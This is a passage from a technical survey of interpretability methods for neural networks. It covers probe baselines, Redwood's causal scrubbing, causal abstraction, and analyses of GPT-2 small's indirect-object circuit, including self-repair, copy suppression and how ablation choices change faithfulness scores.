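A linear probe with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached an accuracy of 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the headroom. Nanda's correction therefore looks even more important than the raw accuracies suggest, because the old linear probe had not been partly right about flips. A nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45%, which is probably too low because Garg trained on far fewer positions than Li's team did.

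The old linear probe's result depends heavily on what the floor includes. If the floor uses only the move number and the square's location, it falls to 0.62, and the probe scores +0.33. Garg therefore recommends declaring the baseline before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several baselines when no single one is clearly right. A floor that approximated flips with rough rules would be higher than 0.80. Given what Lin's team found, it would be useful to add, because it would measure how much of the board local rules can recover on their own.

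### Places, truth and the user's identity

Garg also used only the letters and words of the input to compute floors for three well-known sets of probes on Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that the models represent where named places are. Marks and Tegmark had used labelled statements to find directions that separate true statements from false ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues had read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for a smaller model and the second for the 70-billion-parameter one.

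| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Truth: trained on comparing numbers, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
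| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The claim about world geography holds up. The spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about its location, but the probes recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained. The New York result does not hold up, because names there often include a borough or a number, and predictions based on these clues alone match or beat the probes. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on New York and suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but larger models may simply make better use of the same clues.

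The strength of the evidence for truth directions depends on the test. On the two datasets that compare numbers, wording alone gives 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on either one is weak evidence. Transfer from these datasets to Spanish–English translations is much better evidence, because the wording learned from the first task is useless on the second. But probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones scored only 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger, where chance is 0.50. The probe that scored 0.07 got nearly every statement backwards, so it was tracking something that reverses with the wording. These results support directions that carry truth across some kinds of statement, but not a single direction that works for all of them. They also don't answer the objections to contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, because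 these probes were trained with labels.

The user-attribute scores provide almost no evidence about the model's internals. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was in the text by design. When Garg trained the floor on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones by Llama-2-Chat, it fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that it had partly learned one model's writing style. Llama-2 may still represent its user's attributes, but showing this would require conversations that don't make them obvious. The normalised scores are also unstable here, because a floor of 0.98 leaves headroom of only 0.02, so a difference of one percentage point changes the score by 0.5.

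The scores for places and truth are also approximate. Nobody can calculate how well a perfect predictor would do from a place's name, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive score. The scores could also be too high, because a better predictor might get more out of the same text, which would raise the floor and lower every score. As with any probe, a score above the floor doesn't show that the activations encode the property or that the model uses it. For Othello, the interventions by Li's and Nanda's teams address whether the model uses the board position.

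## Causal scrubbing, 2022–2025

The interventions on Othello-GPT tested one step of an explanation at a time. Most explanations have several steps, and researchers checked them with whatever mix of ablations and patches suited the case. In *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a standard procedure for testing all the steps together. They reasoned that any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable between inputs. The procedure makes all those exchanges at once and gives the explanation a single score based on how much worse the network performs.

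### The algorithm

A researcher states a hypothesis by drawing the network as a graph of computations, drawing a much smaller graph of the algorithm the network supposedly runs, and matching each node of the smaller graph to a node of the network's graph. Unmatched network nodes count as unimportant. The researcher may first redraw the network's graph, for instance by splitting an attention head's output into two terms, as long as the new graph computes the same function.

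Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and outputs true or false. According to the hypothesis, node A tests whether z₁ > 3, node B tests whether z₂ > 3, and node D outputs true if either test succeeds. The number z₃ and a fourth node, C, don't matter. On the inputs (5,6,7) and (8,0,4), z₁ is above 3 both times, so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. B's should not, because z₂ is above 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input.

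The algorithm makes such swaps recursively, working back from the output:

1. Choose a reference input, say (5,6,7), and keep its correct label, "true".
2. For D, choose a random input on which the small graph gives the same answer, such as (1,9,2).
3. For A, choose an input that agrees with (1,9,2) on A's test, such as (2,0,8), where z₁ is also 3 or less. For B, choose one that agrees on B's test, such as (7,4,1).
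4. Take everything unimportant from other random inputs.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and compute its loss against the label from step 1.
6. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the losses.

A now receives z₁ = 2 and B receives z₂ = 4, instead of the reference input's 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "true". But suppose A actually tests whether z₁ > 5. The hypothesis still permits replacing z₁ = 8 with z₁ = 4, and whenever z₂ is 3 or less, that replacement changes a correct "true" to "false", which raises the average loss.

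### The percentage of loss recovered

Redwood's researchers put the result on a scale between two reference points, the intact network's loss and its loss after they shuffle the correct labels among the inputs:

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_shuffled) / (L_model − L_shuffled) × 100%.

For example, suppose one site in the adding network from the first section holds a+b, the network adds c later, and the inputs are random digits. If the reference input is (1,2,3), then under the correct hypothesis the site's activation can come from any input with a+b = 3, and the later step can use any input with c = 3. The output is always 6, so the loss stays at zero and the hypothesis scores 100%.

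Under the rival hypothesis, the site holds b+c and the network adds a later. The site's activation can then come from any input with b+c = 5, such as (7,4,1), where the site actually holds 11. The later step can use any input with a = 1, such as (1,0,8), from which it actually adds 8. The output is 19. Over all inputs, the average squared error is 33, compared with 49.5 for shuffled labels, so the rival scores

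(33 − 49.5) / (0 − 49.5) = 33%.

That score is high for a hypothesis that is wrong about both steps, because the shuffled-label baseline is worse than an uninformed guess. A network that ignored its input and always answered 13.5, the average total, would have an error of 24.75 and score 50%.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's first case study was of a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the nesting depth never becomes negative. The researchers believed from earlier work on the model that two heads test the counts and a third tests the depth.

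| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads test for equal counts, one tests the depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also test whether the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, plus where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As in the second row, plus what the depth head reads at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |

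The second row corrects a mistake in the first. The string ")(()" has equal counts, so the first hypothesis allowed it to replace a balanced string as input to the count heads. But those heads also respond to the closing parenthesis at the start, so their output marked the string as unbalanced. Once the researchers ruled out such swaps, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. They had found the missing condition by plotting the heads' outputs, and they acknowledged that the 88% alone would not have revealed it. Equal counts and the fuller test agree on most strings, so a hypothesis that specifies the wrong test still scores well.

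Further down the table, the scores fall because more specific hypotheses permit more swaps. The last hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 strings in a single run and has a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, a model that ignored the input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, or 87% on Redwood's scale. The last hypothesis's loss is more than twice that, and the 88% scores are barely better than this baseline. However, the scrubbed network stays very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. It still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

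An early version of the claim about the depth head scored 77%. When Redwood's researchers made it more specific, by letting different parts of the activation at each position come from different strings, the score rose to 84%. It rose because the mixing diluted stray signs of imbalance that the hypothesis left out. The researchers did not accept this as an improvement, but the score alone does not distinguish it from a real one.

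### Induction in a two-layer model

The second case study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, a previous-token head passes the induction head information about what came before each token. The researchers used only texts ending in tokens for which induction tends to help. On these texts, the model's loss rose from 0.160 when intact to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. Here 0% means a loss of 0.213 rather than the loss with shuffled labels, so the percentages are not comparable with those for parentheses.

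An induction head takes three kinds of input: queries, keys and values. The query from the current position and the key from an earlier position determine how much attention the earlier position receives, and the value from the earlier position determines what the head copies. In the first hypothesis, each key depended only on the token before its position, through the previous-token head, while each query and value depended only on the token at its own position. The researchers scrubbed each input separately and then all three together.

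| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that exemption with a claim about three of the heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

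The low scores for queries pointed to a gap in the standard account, which ignored that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. Allowing for this raised the combined score from 35% to 62%. The researchers then refined the hypothesis to let the induction heads match several tokens in a row, on the theory that these heads respond more strongly when two consecutive tokens repeat.

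The hypothesis in the fourth row has the highest score, 91%, but it is not the best explanation, because the researchers got that score by exempting four heads from the test. Three of these heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy carries much the same information as the token itself, so the researchers claimed instead that, for the queries, these heads behave as though they attended only to the current token. That claim could have failed the test, and it scored 86%. A hypothesis that "everything matters" would score 100% because it permits no swaps, so a score means little unless the reader also knows how much swapping the hypothesis permits.

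The standard account of induction is therefore incomplete in this model, though its components are real. Redwood's 86% hypothesis still includes the previous-token head, along with several other ways information reaches the induction heads.

### How wrong hypotheses pass

Two hypotheses get the same score if they permit the same swaps. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them a component detects. It also cannot settle the first section's question of whether the site in the adding network holds a+b or stores a and b separately for later layers to add. Swapping (1,2) for (0,3) leaves the total unchanged either way, so the a+b hypothesis scores 100% even if the site stores two numbers.

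Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small artificial networks with known mechanisms to look for such failures. One network took two positive digits and computed whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis that it computed x₀ > x₁ got a perfect score, because the two conditions always agree. Scrubbing cannot distinguish such equivalent computations within a single node of the small graph. Splitting the node into steps adds claims about intermediate results, which scrubbing can refute if they are wrong.

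Errors can also cancel in the average. In another of their examples, the last number in a list is +1 or −1, and the network should return the total of the list but always returns 2 too much. Its average error is 2. According to a false hypothesis, the network ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time nothing changes and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time, +1 becomes −1 and the error disappears. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes +1 and the error is 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. (In their simplest example, the network did no better than with shuffled labels, so the formula divides zero by zero and the claimed 100% has no meaning.)

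Comparing the losses one input at a time would expose the cancellation. Redwood's researchers deliberately compared averages instead, because a network's outputs contain noise that an explanation of its good performance shouldn't have to cover. Under a stricter measure, a researcher would even have to explain the outputs of an untrained network, which does nothing of interest. But averaging can hide systematic errors as well as noise. For example, some networks have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead. On data where the rule works, those components only do harm, so a hypothesis that omits them can lower the scrubbed network's loss and hide other omissions.

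Redwood proposed giving the hypothesis to a critic, who adds whatever further claims would change the result most. A participant in the discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* described a similar test, in which the critic looks for the permitted swaps that lower the score most. In the list example, a critic could always replace the last number with +1, which would raise the average error to 3 and lower the score to 75%.

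Causal scrubbing also requires a dataset with enough matching inputs. It allows a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value at a node, so a hypothesis about a continuous quantity may permit almost no swaps. Redwood gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, for which the dataset probably contains no match.

### Preserved behaviour and predicted changes

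Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network, and treats scrubbing as one of many methods within that theory. Its central test, the interchange intervention, makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm and checks whether their outputs agree. Unlike in scrubbing, the swap may change the network's output, as long as it changes in the way the algorithm predicts.

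The swap from (4,5,7) into (1,2,3), which separated the two hypotheses about the adding network, was an interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing would never make that swap when testing the a+b hypothesis, because the two inputs have different values of a+b (9 and 3).

Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) argue in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that neither causal scrubbing nor interchange testing is strictly stronger. A small graph in which every node stores all its inputs always passes scrubbing, because it permits no swaps that could do damage, but it fails an interchange test because it never computes the network's answer. Interchange tests also compare outputs swap by swap, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

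Scrubbing is also stricter than an ordinary interchange intervention when one node affects another by more than one route. If node B feeds D both directly and through C, scrubbing can run B on one input for the direct route and on another for the route through C, while an interchange intervention gives B a single value for both. The extra mixtures can expose errors that interchange interventions miss, but the number of routes, and with it the computing time, can grow exponentially with the size of the small graph. Both methods check only the final output, so a small graph can pass either test while including steps the network never performs, provided those steps don't affect the answer.

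### One hypothesis at a time

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both need someone to supply the hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab concedes that researchers using causal abstraction may miss the structure that is actually there if they test the wrong hypotheses. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy, also need someone to supply the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing can rank rival hypotheses well when researchers write them down. Scheurer and colleagues built a network that adds four digits in a fixed order, then scrubbed a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order had a loss of zero, as did the order that swapped the first two digits, because the swap doesn't change any intermediate sum. Hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses.

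Nobody has such a list for real networks. A low score, like the 35% for induction, at least prompts researchers to look for what is missing. The 88% for parentheses was more dangerous because it looked like success and the better hypothesis came from a different kind of evidence. A critic could help by adding claims to the hypothesis, but would also have to think of them. Scrubbing makes it easy to compare hypotheses once someone has stated them precisely, but does little to help find the closest rival.

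### Use since 2022

Researchers run the full causal scrubbing algorithm less often than Barez and colleagues suggest when they list it, along with interchange interventions, as a popular way to validate a circuit. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that there had been little follow-up because the method is a nuisance to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers put little effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful. A reply to the review cited some uses, mostly on toy models, including a check of the algorithm that small networks use for modular arithmetic.

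*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, according to one of ACDC's developers.

Shlegeris had also lost confidence in the scores. He wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" about results such as 20% or 50%. He came to think that faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach, and that researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results.

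A low score may instead mean that the test is too demanding, as one early reader of Redwood's proposal feared. The question came up again in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), for which a team at OpenAI trained models with most weights fixed at zero to make their circuits small enough to read. One circuit, which closes a quoted string in Python code, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Even so, the team acknowledged that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and it validated them with mean ablation because scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. Mean ablation tests whether a circuit is enough to perform the task but leaves the activations inside it untouched, so it cannot check the team's descriptions of what each node represents, which scrubbing was designed to test.

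## The indirect-object circuit and what ablation distorts, 2022–2026

Causal scrubbing stayed rare, and most researchers kept judging circuits by the simpler test of faithfulness. The most studied circuit in a language model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Much of what researchers know about how ablation produces misleading results comes from work on this task.

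### The task and the circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each prompt contains the subject's name twice and the indirect object's name once. GPT-2 small assigned the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the subject.

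One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends to one chosen destination without changing its other effects. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three different names.

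| Type of head | Role in the original account |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | Use that copied information to find the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the result to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
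| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" when the regular name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. Given a name to copy, each one put that name among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the standard account, induction heads predict the next token, but in this circuit later heads use their output mainly as a pointer to a position.

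Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have devised these inputs without knowing the circuit.

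### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Ablating everything outside the circuit reduced the average logit difference between the two names from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the model's performance, which is its faithfulness score.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and either one is enough to give the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M:

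incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

This score should be small for every choice of K. In the example, if K is the whole sub-circuit the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still works, so the score is large. A third test, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to make a difference once some suitable set of other heads is removed.

The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. It looked complete when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search for the worst K found sets with incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

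They also scored a smaller circuit that omitted two of the seven types of head, the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had compensated for most of the loss. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

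Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

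Some of this repair needs no backup mechanism at all. Just before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream larger, so removing the head makes this divisor smaller and scales up everything that remains. If the divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

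If a logit is 15, a head adds 0.5 to it, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. Zero ablation can change the divisor especially strongly. For one head in a last attention layer, it sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been increasing that logit.

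Repair also comes from later neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects and lowers the logit by only 0.3.

The word "backup" now looks too narrow. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also move names in some ordinary text, even when nothing is ablated. They suggest that several heads can move names, and that the first one to do so removes the signal that would have activated the others. This explanation is speculative, and other heads do not seem to compensate in the same way when previous-token or induction heads are ablated.

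Despite partial repair, a circuit search can usually still find the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and stand out even after losing part of their measured effect. An ablation study is more likely to misclassify heads near the cut-off.

### Negative name movers and copy suppression

The negative name movers were the oddest part of the circuit because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text.

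They found that the head follows a general rule. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". In the indirect-object prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary" even though it is the right answer. Across the web text, however, the suppression reduces the model's loss.

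The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues then ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. They let each earlier position lower only the logit of its own token, and only if the model was already predicting that token strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output. They acknowledge that the test does not explain how strongly the head will act on a given text, because it used the head's real attention weights.

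Copy suppression also accounts for part of self-repair. With the name movers ablated, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the logit difference partly recovers. The two negative heads contributed 39% of the repair in this task. The backup heads work differently. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and ablating the name movers restores that attention.

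These heads do lower the correct name's logit, as originally observed, but this is one case of something they do throughout ordinary text. The same behaviour probably explains the "anti-copying" heads that Olsson and colleagues had noticed in other models. It is still unclear why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of head 7 turned the model from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea, but a head that formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads would have the same side effect.

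### What each replacement value leaves in place

Wang and colleagues ablated components by replacing their activations with averages taken over the three-name sentences, separately for each template. These averages keep the information that a name comes next, but not which name appeared twice. Averages over the original prompts would also have kept the fact that some name is repeated, because that is true of all of them. Zero ablation, which removes everything, gave noisy results.

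The choice of replacement therefore changes the task a circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same in every text. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information and breaks the model. An earlier study had penalized three discovery algorithms for omitting such connections, but the algorithms had searched with resampling while the answer key assumed zero ablation. Once Miller's team corrected the key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

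Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance. It finds smaller circuits with lower loss than the older methods do. But the constant can still encode information common to every prompt, such as the fact that a name comes next, so researchers still have to specify the task.

Even for a fixed circuit, the ablation method can change the score substantially. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored Wang's circuit on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the whole model. It got 0.96 with mean ablation, 0.91 with optimal ablation and 0.64 with resampling. Resampling probably gave the lowest score because a resampled activation brings in particular names and positions from another sentence, while an average blurs them.

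### What a faithfulness score averages over

Miller's team also repeated Wang's 87% measurement with small changes to the procedure. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position lowered scores further, while ablating individual connections raised them. The version closest to Wang's hypothesis, which specifies both connections and positions, had a median well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Scores also rose when more sentences were included in the average, and they were higher when the repeated name came first in the prompt.

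The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Wang's method divides the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 1.5/2.25 = 67%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

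The example also shows a second problem: neither figure describes what happened on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The most extreme scores probably come from dividing by a model difference close to zero, but scores on typical prompts also varied widely. The circuit matched the model on average, but it did not match on many individual prompts.

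An average can also make an explanation look more general than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the whole indirect-object task but was active only when the repeated name came first. If a feature adds 1 to the logit difference in half the prompts and nothing in the rest, its average effect of 0.5 can suggest that it matters for all of them. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. It also warns that searching for a subgroup after seeing the results is risky, because some subgroup will usually fit.

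### Thousands of analyses of one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much all these choices could change the conclusion by running a multiverse study, which repeats an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst would write an incompatible one.

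The study used only GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule and 8,279 did not. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how many components take part.

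Two analyses chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the circuit lies in early layers and has many components. The next, at 28.5%, was that it lies in late layers and has few. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either one. The choice of metric had the most influence, but even pairs of analyses that used the same metric disagreed 59.4% of the time.

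Circuit size inflates these figures. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. About 18% of all pairs have exactly those sizes. Size also explains much of the conflict between the early-layer and late-layer claims. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which can only be the early-layer one, given how often it occurs. These circuits therefore provide two-thirds of the support for that claim.

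Mahale recognised the problem and reported the comparison with size held fixed. Disagreement then fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits of the same size. The search methods are therefore finding something real about the model, and the 73.2% is best read as the result of leaving size unspecified along with everything else. But even with size fixed and the claim limited to layers, more than a quarter of pairs disagreed.

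### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits computed the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a case where they do in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the correct output after "A B C D … A B C" was "D". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data, added a mixed control, and extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

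Circuits from different bands had different connections, but this didn't seem to mean that the model handled rare and common words separately. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The team then trained small transformers that did use two separate rules, and the same tests detected the difference, so the tests could find specialisation.

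They also found that a common shortcut hides these patterns. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. The shortcut raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Mahale replies that the indirect-object circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than their accuracy alone would produce. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems, because the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve, and circuits that fail at a task have little function to compare. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and their low kappa means they made their few mistakes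 on different prompts.

Bayat Makou's team also changed the input words and kept a single search method, while Mahale changed the method, the metric and the size. The first kind of change could give interchangeable circuits even if the second does not. Overlap is also a fragile measure. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two versions of a model trained to write proofs. The circuits seemed to share most of their top attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

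### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers with many candidate circuits need a score to choose the best one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness works for this. They ran four search methods on four tasks, including the indirect-object task, in pretrained language models and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. Their faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. For almost every task, they called a circuit better if it matched the model's answer more often on new prompts.

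With resampling, faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. These errors usually lowered agreement by only one or two percentage points on average. Other replacements could lead to larger losses. When the team made candidates by altering Wang's circuit directly, zero ablation misranked 19.5% of pairs, which lowered agreement by 15 points on average.

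Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The heads inside a circuit still run during the test, but they receive replaced signals from outside it. A circuit that happens to tolerate those signals can score higher than one that is closer to what the model normally does. This is the spoofing that Li and Janson described, and here it affects which explanation scores best.

To test the idea, the team took 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's true signals on some of the excluded connections, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and it also worked on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which partly explains the high total. In 60 cases, restoring the inputs of about 5% of the eligible components was enough, which is stronger evidence.

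This study also used ablation to define "better", because the team measured agreement with resampled signals outside the circuit. The results therefore show only that two ablation-based measures often disagree. That disagreement is still a problem for anyone who reports just one of them, and the restorations are good evidence that the replaced signals are partly responsible for it.

### The model's own mistakes

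Zhang's team looked at the prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. These are only 884 of the 100,000 prompts in the test set, so they hardly affect an average. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts without explaining how the model works, so the baseline for agreement on this task is very high.

With mean ablation, Wang's circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. Across this circuit and those from three automated methods, agreement ranged from 97.3% to 99.5% on correct answers and from 11.4% to 41.7% on errors. Agreement on errors was low even though the automated methods had trained or searched for circuits that match the model's full output, including its mistakes.

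Circuits may reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers partly because errors tend to be close calls, which any disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several other tasks but remained for every circuit tested on the indirect-object task. The rarity of errors in the examples used to find a circuit doesn't fully explain the gap either. On a set of science questions, the model Gemma erred on 38% of those examples, yet one circuit reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On a task about documenting Python functions, however, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

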